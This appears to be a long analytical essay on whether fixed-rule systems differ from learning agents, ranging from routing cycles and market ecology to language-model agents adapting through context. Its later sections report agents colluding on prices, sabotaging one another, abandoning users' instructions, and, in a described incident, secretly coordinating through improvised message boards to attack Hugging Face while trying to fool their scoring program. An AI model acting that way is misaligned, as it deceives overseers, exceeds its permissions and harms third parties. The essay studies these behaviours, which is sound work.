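A two-step path is available only while the network in the middle is using its own direct link. If that network switches to a longer path, the one relying on it goes back to its direct link. Suppose network 1 is going through 3, while 2 and 3 are using their direct links. One possible sequence of updates is:

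| Update | Network 1 uses | Network 2 uses | Network 3 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–3–0 | 2–0 | 3–0 |
| 3 switches to its preferred path | 1–3–0 (out of date) | 2–0 | 3–2–0 |
| 1 goes back to its direct link | 1–0 | 2–0 | 3–2–0 |
| 2 switches to its preferred path | 1–0 | 2–1–0 | 3–2–0 (out of date) |
| 3 goes back to its direct link | 1–0 | 2–1–0 | 3–0 |
| 1 switches to its preferred path | 1–3–0 | 2–1–0 (out of date) | 3–0 |
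| 2 goes back to its direct link | 1–3–0 | 2–0 | 3–0 |

The last row is the same as the first, so the sequence can repeat forever. The networks wouldn't settle under a different order of updates either. In a stable outcome, each network would use its two-step path exactly when its preferred neighbour used a direct link. Direct and two-step paths would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

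Two networks that each prefer to go through the other can alternate between paths. There are two stable outcomes, just as either robot can yield to the other at the door, and the pair settles into one of them if either network updates alone. But if they always update at the same moment, both switch to the two-step path, find it unavailable, and switch back, as the two-second robots do.

Simulation would immediately expose the conflict among three networks, but the general problem is much harder. Griffin and Wilfong proved that deciding whether a set of BGP rules has any stable outcome is NP-hard, and NP-complete even with a single destination. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one without the work growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

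The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether the variables on a list can be set to true or false so that every condition on another list is met. Each variable becomes a pair of networks that can settle in two ways, one for true and one for false. In the version in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002), each condition has its own group of networks with circular preferences, which stops cycling only if the condition is met. The whole network has a stable outcome exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast, general test for stability would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, and nobody has found a fast general method for doing that.

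This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks may be easy to check. Griffin and colleagues also found a condition on the rankings that guarantees stability. In 1999 Griffin and Wilfong knew of no routing instability caused by such a conflict, and in 2002 it was still unclear whether conflicts had caused any of the observed instability. The theorem shows that fixed rules can produce endless cycles and that predicting them can be very hard, but not that they are common.

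### What learning could still add

These examples refute premise 3 if it is read as a claim about kind rather than degree. Fixed rules can produce runaway growth and endless cycles, or let one agent dominate another, even when each component works correctly. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) count even a simple heating controller as an agent and include deterministic agents among those whose interactions can create risks for a whole society.

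Defenders of the co-adaptation view could reply that engineers can simulate known fixed rules in advance. Anyone who had both booksellers' rules could have found the problem with one multiplication, and Griffin and Wilfong needed to consider only sixteen possible sets of routes to prove that their three networks never settle. But learning agents may have changed their policies by the time the simulation finishes.

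This reply is partly right, but it assumes the rules are known. Neither bookseller had any obvious way to see the other's program. Griffin and colleagues note that network operators don't widely share their routing policies, or publish only incomplete versions. Even with full information, working out how the rules will interact may take too much computation.

A simulation of fixed rules can also go out of date, even though the rules don't change. Griffin and Wilfong describe three networks that reach a popular website through a fast fourth network. Their routes settle at once, and the networks would pass any joint test of normal operation. If the link between the fourth network and the website fails, all three fall back on backup rules that nobody has tried together. Those rules form the same circle as in the table, and the routes start to cycle.

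Still, learning could make such failures more frequent. The textbook spiral required two ratios whose product was greater than 1, and sellers with fixed ratios can't move into that condition over time. Sellers that keep adjusting their ratios might reach a bad combination that their designers would never have chosen. They might also leave it sooner, since a program that learned from its sales would have some reason to abandon a price of $2 million. These examples don't show which effect is larger.

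Learning could also make failures harder to diagnose and repair, which is already difficult with fixed rules. Networks can limit routing cycles by ignoring a route for a while if it keeps changing, but Griffin and Wilfong point out that this only slows the cycle and gives operators too little information to find its source. Still, once operators find the conflicting rules and change one, the conflict stays resolved until somebody edits the rules again or the network changes. A failed link or an edited rule can leave a log entry, so engineers can see when to test again. A learning agent's policy can drift into a bad combination through thousands of small updates, none of which would seem to engineers like a reason to repeat the test.

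## Where fixed-rule automation ends and learning begins

The argument so far depends on being able to tell whether an agent's policy has changed. The Ethernet computers make this harder, because their fixed rule gave different waits depending on a stored count of collisions. A delivery robot that learns from experience also stores a number and updates it. It isn't obvious why we should call the robot's number a policy but the Ethernet computers' number only a counter.

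### Any learner is also a fixed rule

The equation for learning agents was $(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) = G(x_t, \theta_t;\, \eta)$, with $x$ for actions and environment, $\theta$ for policies and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Now write $z_t = (x_t, \theta_t)$. The equation becomes

$$z_{t+1} = G(z_t;\, \eta),$$

which has the same form as the equation for fixed agents. $G$ never changes, and $\eta$ now plays the part of the constants that an engineer can look up. The only difference is in what we count as the system's state.

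The same step works for a single agent. Let $s_t$ contain its weights and everything in its memory, including its latest observation. Then

$$a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_{t+1}),$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation and $u$ carries out both the memory update and the learning algorithm. Neither $\pi$ nor $u$ changes over time. If the learning rate shrinks as the agent gains experience, $s_t$ also needs a step counter. If the agent trains on saved interactions, those go into $s_t$ too.

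Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) define agents with finite memory this way in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*. They note that the form covers any such agent without access to random bits, including DQN and MuZero, two well-known systems that learned to play games. An agent that draws truly random numbers while it learns needs a $u$ that involves chance, but that $u$ can still be fixed. A doorway robot's program might shorten the wait by 0.1 seconds after a delay and lengthen it by 0.3 seconds after a near-collision, and that program is the same in week ten as on the first day.

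Control engineers have worked with a version of this idea for decades. In their lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström describe Feldbaum's "dual control", a method for controlling a process whose properties are not all known. The controller keeps a probability distribution over those properties and the current state of the process, and one control law turns that distribution into an action. Learning about the process is just a change in the distribution. They call the approach conceptually very interesting but, unfortunately, very complicated.

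Conversely, any fixed rule can be described as a learner. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) treats learning as a search through a set of simpler policies, called a basis. It proves that any agent in any environment can be seen as switching between the members of a basis that doesn't contain the agent, and that there are infinitely many such bases. For a thermostat, one such basis is "heater always on" and "heater always off". As long as the weather keeps changing, the thermostat never settles on either, which makes it a continual learner relative to that basis.

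Abel and colleagues deny that this makes the concept meaningless. They suspect that any definition of learning needs a reference point that someone has to choose. They add that engineering narrows the choice in practice. Someone who builds a neural network has already chosen a basis (all the possible settings of its weights) and a training method that moves among them.

This is a good defence of the word "learning", but it makes the answer depend partly on how engineers describe their system, which doesn't affect whether a test result will still hold next month. For safety, we need to know which parts of a system's state can change in use, and how far those changes can shift its behaviour away from what the testers saw.

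### From a thermostat to a language model

A thermostat that turns the heater on below 19°C and off above 21°C needs one bit of memory, because at 20°C it leaves the heater as it was. That bit changes over minutes or hours, but the designer chose every response.

Internet congestion control stores a number, the current sending rate. In the classic version, a computer sends one more packet of data in each round trip (the time a packet takes to arrive and an acknowledgement to come back) than in the last, until a packet gets lost. It then halves its rate and starts increasing it again. The rate can change many times a second, but always by a formula the designers chose.

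This formula lets two senders adapt to each other. Suppose connections A and B share a link that drops packets from both whenever their total reaches 40 per round trip. A is sending 30 and B is sending 10. Both halve their rates, to 15 and 5, and ten round trips later they reach 25 and 15. After the next halving and climb, they reach 22.5 and 17.5. The gap halves each time, so the two approach equal shares. If "send 30 packets" counts as A's policy, this is co-adaptation, and it works well.

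An adaptive controller also changes the formula's constants. Bernhardsson and Åström draw it as two loops. The first is ordinary feedback, such as an autopilot moving a control surface to correct an error. The second, usually slower, adjusts the first loop's parameters, such as how far the surface moves for an error of a given size. The designer chooses the few parameters that can change and how they change, and the data determine their values. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2018) describes such systems as learning within a restricted domain, with the help of prior information. That restriction doesn't guarantee safety. Åström lists the 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane among the disasters of an era when engineers would "develop an idea, hack a system and fly it".

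Suppose a shop forecasts demand with a statistical model that its operator refits each month. The coefficients may change at each refit but not in between. The operator chose the form of the model and can inspect each new version before using it. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) accept that periodic retraining is a learning rule, but they distinguish retraining by human operators from updates the system triggers itself. On this view, the model and its operator learn together, although the model alone is fixed. If two rival shops set prices from their forecasts and refit their models on sales that depend on each other's prices, the shops co-adapt even though neither program alters itself.

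Online reinforcement learners keep updating from rewards while in use. Behdin and colleagues give the example of Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Every 1.5 to 2 hours, its developers release a version, collect users' responses and train on them. The procedure is similar to a monthly refit but happens roughly 400 times as often. The developers chose the reward and the learning method, and the model learns from the data how to respond to a particular piece of code.

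Their other example is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which began learning online in 2021. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Its developers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before releasing it globally, they tested it by alternating between policies in live use.

A language model with fixed weights and a growing memory does not fit the pattern. Its weights change less than an autopilot's parameters, but its memory can change with every message, and no developer wrote a rule for how a particular note should affect later actions. In principle, such a system can do anything a learner with changing weights can do. *Fixed-weight networks can learn* (Cotter and Conwell, 1990) proved that recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, can approximate most weight-changing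 learning algorithms then in use without changing their own weights. These networks store what they learn in their activity instead.

The theorem shows what is possible, but today's language models may fall well short of it. Behdin and colleagues agree that a model's context can count as part of a learner's hidden state, but they consider it an open question whether a limited context lets an agent explore enough or work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward.

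### Capital that moves among fixed strategies

In the last case, no single program needs to learn anything. A population of programs can change because the successful ones gain a larger share. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, studied this in a simulated market with one stock, one bond and three kinds of trader:

- **Value investors** estimate what the stock is worth from its past dividends, and hold more of it when the price is below that estimate.
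- **Trend followers** buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen.
- **Noise traders** act mostly at random, with a slight tendency to buy when the stock is cheap.

The trading rules stay the same throughout, but the amount of money behind each one changes. If strategy $i$ has wealth $W_i$ and earns a return $\pi_i$ on a given day, then

$$W_i(t+1) = \bigl(1 + f\,\pi_i(t)\bigr)\,W_i(t).$$

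With $f = 1$, each strategy reinvests its profits. A higher $f$ means outside investors also move money towards strategies that have done well.

Scholl and colleagues first held each of the three strategies' wealth constant and measured how the market behaved at each combination. Each strategy's returns depended strongly on how much money the others had, and prices became unstable when trend followers held most of the wealth. The way the strategies affected each other also depended on how wealth was divided. Near the point where all three earned the same average return, each one gained if any of the others grew. Where value investors held 55% of the wealth, they did worse when trend followers grew, while trend followers gained from having more value investors to trade against. Scholl and colleagues compare this to predators and prey.

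They then let the wealth move. On average, it drifted towards the point where returns were equal, at about 2% a year, but after 200 simulated years the shares in individual runs were often more than 20% away from that point. In one run that began there, random gains and losses took the market into the unstable region several times, each time causing a burst of volatility. The worst bursts came when value investors suddenly lost wealth while trend followers had a lot of it. The wealth of the three groups accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility during this run, and 33% of the variation in how far the price strayed from the stock's fundamental value.

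Those percentages measure how well a formula fitted the run that Scholl and colleagues derived it from, not how well it would predict another run. The strategies aren't perfectly fixed either, because value investors keep re-estimating dividend growth from new data. By the standards of adaptive control, that is already a small amount of learning. Farmer's earlier paper *Market force, ecology, and evolution* found that a mixture of value investing and trend following could produce cycles of boom and bust, so moving capital isn't the only source of turbulence. Moving capital adds a way for the market to drift from a calm mixture to a turbulent one.

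This drift has the same mathematical form as learning. Let $w_i$ be strategy $i$'s share of total wealth. Dividing its new wealth by the new total gives

$$w_i(t+1) = w_i(t)\,\frac{1 + f\,\pi_i(t)}{1 + f\sum_j w_j(t)\,\pi_j(t)}.$$

A strategy gains share exactly when it earns more than the wealth-weighted average. A single trader who picked strategy $i$ with probability $w_i$ and updated those probabilities with this equation would be what learning theorists call a multiplicative-weights learner with learning rate $f$. So the market as a whole learns even if none of its programs does. In Scholl and colleagues' market, this learning happens through changes in the traders' account balances. In a related model by Lux and Marchesi, which *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) describes, the investors themselves learn, switching between trend following and value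 investing according to which earns more.

Selection can be very slow, because a slightly better strategy can take centuries to stand out from luck. Scholl and colleagues calculate that confirming a 20% improvement in return relative to risk over holding a broad share index would take about 400 years. Varying $f$ from 0.1 to 3 made little difference to how fast their market approached its long-run pattern, because noise dominated. Selection among software agents could be much faster if customers can compare two products in an afternoon and cancel one.

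### Four criteria

A line between fixed-rule automation and learning is useful here if it separates systems whose test results can go out of date without anyone editing the system from those whose results stay valid. There are at least four obvious candidates, and the table shows whether each would count a given system as a learner.

| System | Its weights or parameters change | Its behaviour changes with experience | Its designer didn't specify the responses | It has too many possible states to test |
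|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No |
| Congestion control, one connection | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adaptive controller | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Model refitted monthly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Depends on its size |
| Online reinforcement learner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Language model with memory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed strategies with moving capital | No | Yes | No | No |

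Changing weights are the easiest sign of learning to check, but this criterion misses the language model and the market, both of which can move well away from their tested behaviour. It also includes an autopilot whose single parameter can only vary between 1 and 2, even though engineers could test that whole range. And a programmer can get around the criterion by moving a number from the weights to memory.

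The second criterion, behaviour that changes with experience, counts every system in the table as a learner, including the thermostat.

The third question is whether the designer specified the responses. Nobody specified the moves of Littman's soccer player, but it stopped learning once he froze its policy. The robots at the doorway do learn, but an engineer wrote the exact formula that adjusts their waits. Known rules don't guarantee predictable behaviour. Even SIPRI's essay takes its example of a catastrophic interaction, the "flash crash" of 2010, from trading algorithms that long predate language-model agents.

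The number of possible states is the criterion that comes closest to what a tester needs to know. Two doorway robots with ten possible waits each have 100 combinations, and a team could test all of them. Behdin and colleagues' example of a tiny neural network has 64 parameters, and even with only ten settings for each, it would have $10^{64}$ combinations. But some fixed systems, such as a network of conflicting routing rules, are also too large to test fully. The criterion also classes the doorway robots as fixed, even though a test of one pair of waits can be out of date by week ten. That mistake may be harmless if testers cover every pair. Scholl and colleagues could map the market's behaviour across the whole range of wealth shares because the three strategies' shares add up to 100%, so two numbers are enough to describe them.

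### The best case for a sharp line

A better candidate for the boundary comes from control engineering. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an early encyclopaedia article, accepts that every controller is adaptive in some sense, but distinguishes two ways of adapting. In open-loop adaptation, the controller estimates the current conditions and applies the policy assigned in advance to those conditions. In closed-loop adaptation, it measures how well its own policies have worked and uses the result to choose the next one.

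The article illustrates this with a simple servo, a device that moves something towards a target position by correcting its error. If someone reverses the sign of the input, so that left looks like right, the servo pushes the wrong way and oscillates. A person doing the same task reverses their response in less than half a second.

This looks like a difference in kind. A servo can only apply its designer's idea of what works, so a thermostat with its wiring reversed would go on heating a hot room. Congestion control has a similar weakness on a poor wireless link, where the classic formula slows down even though interference causes the losses and sending less doesn't prevent them. A closed-loop system can detect that the designer's idea was wrong. It can also learn what works against a particular partner, which is how a learner comes to exploit another agent. An online reinforcement learner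 passes the test, as does a market in which losing strategies lose capital. The monthly forecast also passes, with a delay of up to a month.

Even a very simple system can pass the closed-loop test. Suppose an engineer adds one instruction to the servo, telling it to reverse direction if the error has grown for a whole second. The servo now measures its own performance and changes its policy, so it is a closed-loop adaptive system, but it has only two modes and the engineer can quickly test both. A system that fails the test can still change its behavior. For example, a language model may act differently as its memory fills with other agents' messages, even if it never checks whether its earlier actions worked. The closed-loop test identifies an important cause of change, but it is little help in predicting how much change to expect.

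The article treats the line as temporary. Once engineers fully understand an adaptive controller, they can use it as a fixed policy in a larger adaptive system. Its author predicts that "the 'adaptive controllers' of today will become the 'control policies' of tomorrow".

A sharp line is also practical. An inspector can confirm that a model's weights are the approved ones by comparing two files, which is much easier than measuring how adaptive a system is. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask whether the weights have changed, provided they don't treat an unchanged file as proof of unchanged behaviour.

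### Range, speed, persistence and authorship

The difference is better treated as one of degree, because a learner can gradually turn into a fixed rule. In their work on continual learning, Abel and colleagues compared two Q-learners in an environment that switched at random among ten sets of rules, on average once every thousand steps. The learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1 earned more reward because it kept adjusting after each switch. The other learner's rate gradually fell to zero, so it ended as fixed-rule automation, though no particular step marks the change. Abel and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever settle on a member of a given basis, although special cases may be easier.

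At least four dimensions matter for testing. The first is range, meaning how much an agent's behaviour can vary across the internal states it might reach. A thermostat has a tiny range, while a language model with a browser has an enormous one. Abel and colleagues' work on bounded agents suggests measuring range by the smallest number of internal states that could produce the agent's behaviour in every future it might meet. That number would be hard to calculate for a real system, but testers should try to estimate it. The number of weights is a poor guide to range, since a network with a billion changing weights could still choose the same action every time.

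How fast a system changes matters relative to how long a test takes. If an evaluation takes a week, a model refitted monthly will usually still be in use when the results arrive, but a system on Cursor Tab's cycle could have gone through 84 to 112 versions. The wealth shares in Scholl and colleagues' market would have barely moved in that week.

Persistence is how long one event continues to affect what the agent does. A thermostat keeps no record of last week's weather, and a congestion-control program loses its sending rate when the connection closes, so restarting either restores the system that engineers tested. A learner's weights and a language model's saved notes can survive a restart, so an early accident can shape behaviour for months, as it did when a passer-by delayed one of the doorway robots. But persistence also depends on the operator, who could wipe an agent's notes every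 night and lose anything useful it had learned.

Authorship is how much of the response a person chose. It affects how well engineers can predict a change, rather than only detect it. The designers of congestion control know that a lost packet will halve the sending rate, even if they can't predict when the loss will occur. With an online learner, designers know what reward it will pursue but usually can't predict what it will do to get it. When people chose little of the response, testers have to experiment to find the direction of change.

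A system can rate high on one of these dimensions and low on another. Congestion control is fast but has a narrow range and little persistence. A large forecasting model that its operator refits each month may have a wide range, but it changes slowly enough for people to test each version. A frozen language model whose notes survive for months can combine wide range, high speed and long persistence with little authorship. By these measures, it is less like a thermostat than the learning robots at the doorway are, even though the robots' policies change in use and the model's weights never do.

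## Agents with frozen weights that still adapt to one another

While a language model works on a task, its weights stay the same but its context changes. The context is everything the model reads before its next output, such as its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of its commands and any saved notes. With weights $\phi$ and context $c_t$ at step $t$, the model chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid c_t;\, \phi)$. When two agents exchange messages, each agent's output enters the other's context, so each can change how the other acts even though $\phi$ never changes.

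Supporters of the frozen-agent view worry about this in-context adaptation because it is fast. A language model can pick up a new strategy from a single message. Many deployed agents will also be copies of the same few models, and copies tend to act alike.

### Nine days of replies

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, chat access and virtual machines for two weeks. During that time, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and often tried to make them misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The software loaded each agent's operating instructions into its context at every turn, and the agents could rewrite both those instructions and their saved notes.

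In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with some thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words). During that time, the agents designed a protocol for working together and saved it as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. Flux also scheduled a job to keep checking for new messages from Ash.

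The long exchange is weak evidence of adaptation, because two email accounts with automatic replies could produce one. The protocol is better evidence, since it grew out of the conversation and the agents could use it later, but the test didn't measure whether it changed what they did afterwards. Some other attempts to start a loop failed. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed, it stopped after about three minutes. In an earlier exchange that had alarmed the agents' owner, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages, so it wasn't a loop. Shapira and colleagues also found that the agents rarely acted on their own initiative and usually asked people for detailed instructions.

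### Copies that act alike

Most of the evidence about copies comes from experiments Anthropic published in August 2026. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

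None of these results requires the agents to influence one another. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing a particular name in a given situation, about 18 of 30 copies will choose it even if each works alone.

Such similarity is harmless in a branch name, but it can turn a rare mistake into a large failure. If every copy of a model makes a serious mistake in the same 1% of situations, 100 copies will all fail together in those situations and not at all in the others. A group of 100 unrelated agents that each fail 1% of the time, but in different situations, would make the same number of mistakes on average, typically one or two at a time. A test of any one agent would find a 1% failure rate in either group.

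More generally, let $q(s)$ be the chance that one copy fails in situation $s$. The chance that $n$ copies all fail is the average of $q(s)^n$ across situations, whereas for unrelated agents it is the $n$th power of the average of $q(s)$. In the example, the chance that all copies fail is 1% however many there are, while the chance that three unrelated agents all fail is one in a million.

Shared flaws aren't a new kind of risk, because copies of a fixed program have them too. But an engineer can read a simple program to find out what all its copies will do. A general-purpose agent's habits affect its behaviour in situations nobody thought to list, including how it titles its stories.

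Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude. But it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not give these tasks to people or to a mix of models for comparison.

### Common reactions, imitation and co-adaptation

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

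The requests came from simple programs, so this is partly a fixed-rule failure, although language models wrote the rules during the run. (When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it similarly left two scripts running with nothing to stop them.) But we can't tell from the totals why the agents wrote such aggressive programs. Each may have reacted to the same instructions by choosing a high rate at the start. One agent may have tried a high rate and the others copied it. Or they may have co-adapted, each raising its rate because the others had raised theirs.

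Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running the same agents under three conditions. The table shows the conditions under which the behaviour should appear for each explanation, if that explanation is right.

| Explanation | Agents can't observe one another | Agents see a recording of the others | Agents interact live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common reaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
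| Imitation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Co-adaptation | No | Only partly, if at all | Yes |

A recording acts as a fixed partner because it doesn't respond. For the job queue, the first condition would give each agent its own queue, and the second would add recorded traffic from an earlier run. Frozen weights make such experiments easier because researchers can restart every agent from the same state as often as they like. Replacing half the agents with another company's model would also show whether the behaviour depends on the agents being copies of one model.

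Anthropic made a similar comparison in another experiment. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups using Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, were right in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups using the other models in only 17–36%. The models could solve the problem, so something went wrong in the discussion. The agents may have gone along with an apparent consensus, which would be a form of imitation, or they may never have mentioned what only they knew.

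Identical agents can also become less alike by communicating. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 software projects, along with a forum for sharing their work. The agents built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, which were told to search only the core parts of each project, found 21 using 6.5 million. In those core parts, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

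### Price floors and truces

In the pricing experiment, Anthropic used a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. There were between three and eight sellers with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. If the sellers compete only once, the standard prediction is that they undercut one another until the price reaches the wholesale cost. Over many rounds, higher prices can last if sellers expect a price cut to provoke retaliation.

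When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 wholesale and that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public price board to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

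An explicit agreement requires each side to respond to the other, so the private-channel runs involve at least some mutual adjustment. The speed of agreement suggests that a common reaction also helped, since an agent inclined to propose a price floor is probably inclined to accept one from a copy of itself. Price matching is harder to interpret because a one-line program could produce it by copying the lowest listed price, which would be imitation rather than mutual adjustment.

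Researchers could test this by putting one agent against scripted sellers. If it matched an unusual price such as 13.47, that would be evidence of copying. They could then compare scripted rivals that never react with rivals that cut their prices whenever the agent does. If the agent undercut the first group but learned not to undercut the second, it would be adapting to how its rivals react. Scripted rivals could show that one agent adapts to others, but a run with live agents would be needed to show that the others adapt to it.

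Anthropic's best example of co-adaptation is an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Over four hours, they acted as if the others were deliberately getting in their way, and they sabotaged one another, responding to each new defence with a stronger attack.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either never reached a settlement or ended when one agent locked the others out. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, which Anthropic defines as requiring all the agents to agree. Some of those truces came only after one agent had locked out the rest and then reversed the lockout.

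Here the three agents had identical weights and almost identical instructions, and a lone agent would have had nobody to fight. A recording couldn't reproduce a truce either, because it can't accept an offer. So the agents did adapt to one another within a few hours. Someone who had seen the first 60 Mythos 5 runs could still have predicted the outcomes of almost all of the next 60. This applies only to this starting point, and adding a few saved notes from an earlier fight might change the result.

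A truce may not be what the users wanted, either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. One agent proposed a contest it expected to win.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR estimates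 that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks with no solution. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work, and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. The scoring program was simpler than they assumed, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

Some of this behaviour looks like agents reacting in the same way to the same situation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The board itself is further evidence. Agents had used an earlier one until OpenAI rebuilt the system in early July, which erased their messages. Within a day of the evaluations restarting, new agents had begun communicating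 by a different method. They couldn't have learned this from the erased messages, so the tendency must have come from their weights and their situation.

METR's history of mailboxes shows a practice that began as a common reaction and then spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main list had become too long. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes another agent inspected it and copied the setup, noting in its written reasoning that this was a new convention.

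On 11 July, after one agent reported a breakthrough and another confirmed it, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents may have imitated one another, or hundreds of copies may have reacted alike to the same news. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes between behaviour that spreads from one agent to another and behaviour triggered by something in a shared environment. A message board can produce both, because each post is a message from a peer and also part of the environment that every copy sees.

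The agents also adapted to one another. They divided up the work, and one coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received an assignment from the coordinator, either directly or through others. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. At least 19 agents adopted the practice and sent 429 signed messages.

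According to OpenAI, some of the copies called the attack unethical and refused to join. Another hesitated over whether it had permission, but went ahead after a peer posted an approval with a six-minute deadline.

These figures are less representative than they look. The 90% figure covers 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board, out of tens of thousands that ran. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to persuade. It also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and expects some of their errors to remain in its report.

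### Were the weights changing?

The July agents are an imperfect example for the frozen-agent view because the behaviour began during training. They did change how they behaved within days by reading one another's messages, and OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations, which normally leave a model's weights unchanged.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began to reply, which created the first message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the model behind most of the July activity was in training while this board existed. In rare cases, training rewarded agents for using improvised channels, which reinforced the habit. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as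 sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training that taught agents to collaborate through an approved tool.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also notes that at least some OpenAI models interacted with the group during training, so the incident isn't a clean example of frozen agents. In May and June, agents learned in an environment that other learning agents were changing, which fits premises 1 and 2. In July, models trained this way adapted further by reading messages. Unlike separate learners, copies of one model share weights, so when one copy earns a reward during training for an improvised message, the update makes every later copy more likely to send one.

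Nobody has reported how the model would have behaved in the same evaluation if it hadn't encountered other agents during training. OpenAI could find out by training a version in isolated environments and giving it the same impossible tasks. If agents running that version still built a message board, the tendency wouldn't depend on encountering other agents during training. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

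A smaller case may be a clearer example of agents adapting to one another with frozen weights. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Outside testers can't normally update a company's model, so its weights were probably fixed throughout, but Anthropic's earlier training may have encouraged this kind of coordination.

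### Learning under another name?

A defender of the co-adaptation view could reply that in-context adaptation is learning. Suppose a seller notes which prices its rivals matched and uses the note to set its next price. It has changed its policy in response to its results, whether it stores the lesson in its weights or in a text file. Of the criteria for learning, only the one that requires a change in weights or parameters clearly excludes this seller. If the reply is right, premise 1 is already true of many agents, and it does not depend on a forecast that deployed systems will start updating their weights.

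Another Anthropic experiment supports this. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent got no warning that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. So a model with fixed weights can work out during a run which partners to trust, and newer models do it better.

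But some in-context changes are hard to call learning. The agent that went ahead after a peer's approval hadn't learned anything about what worked. Its behavior changed the way a thermostat's does when somebody turns the dial. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. That is a large change in the models' policy, but it came from people's choices and not from anything the models learned through experience.

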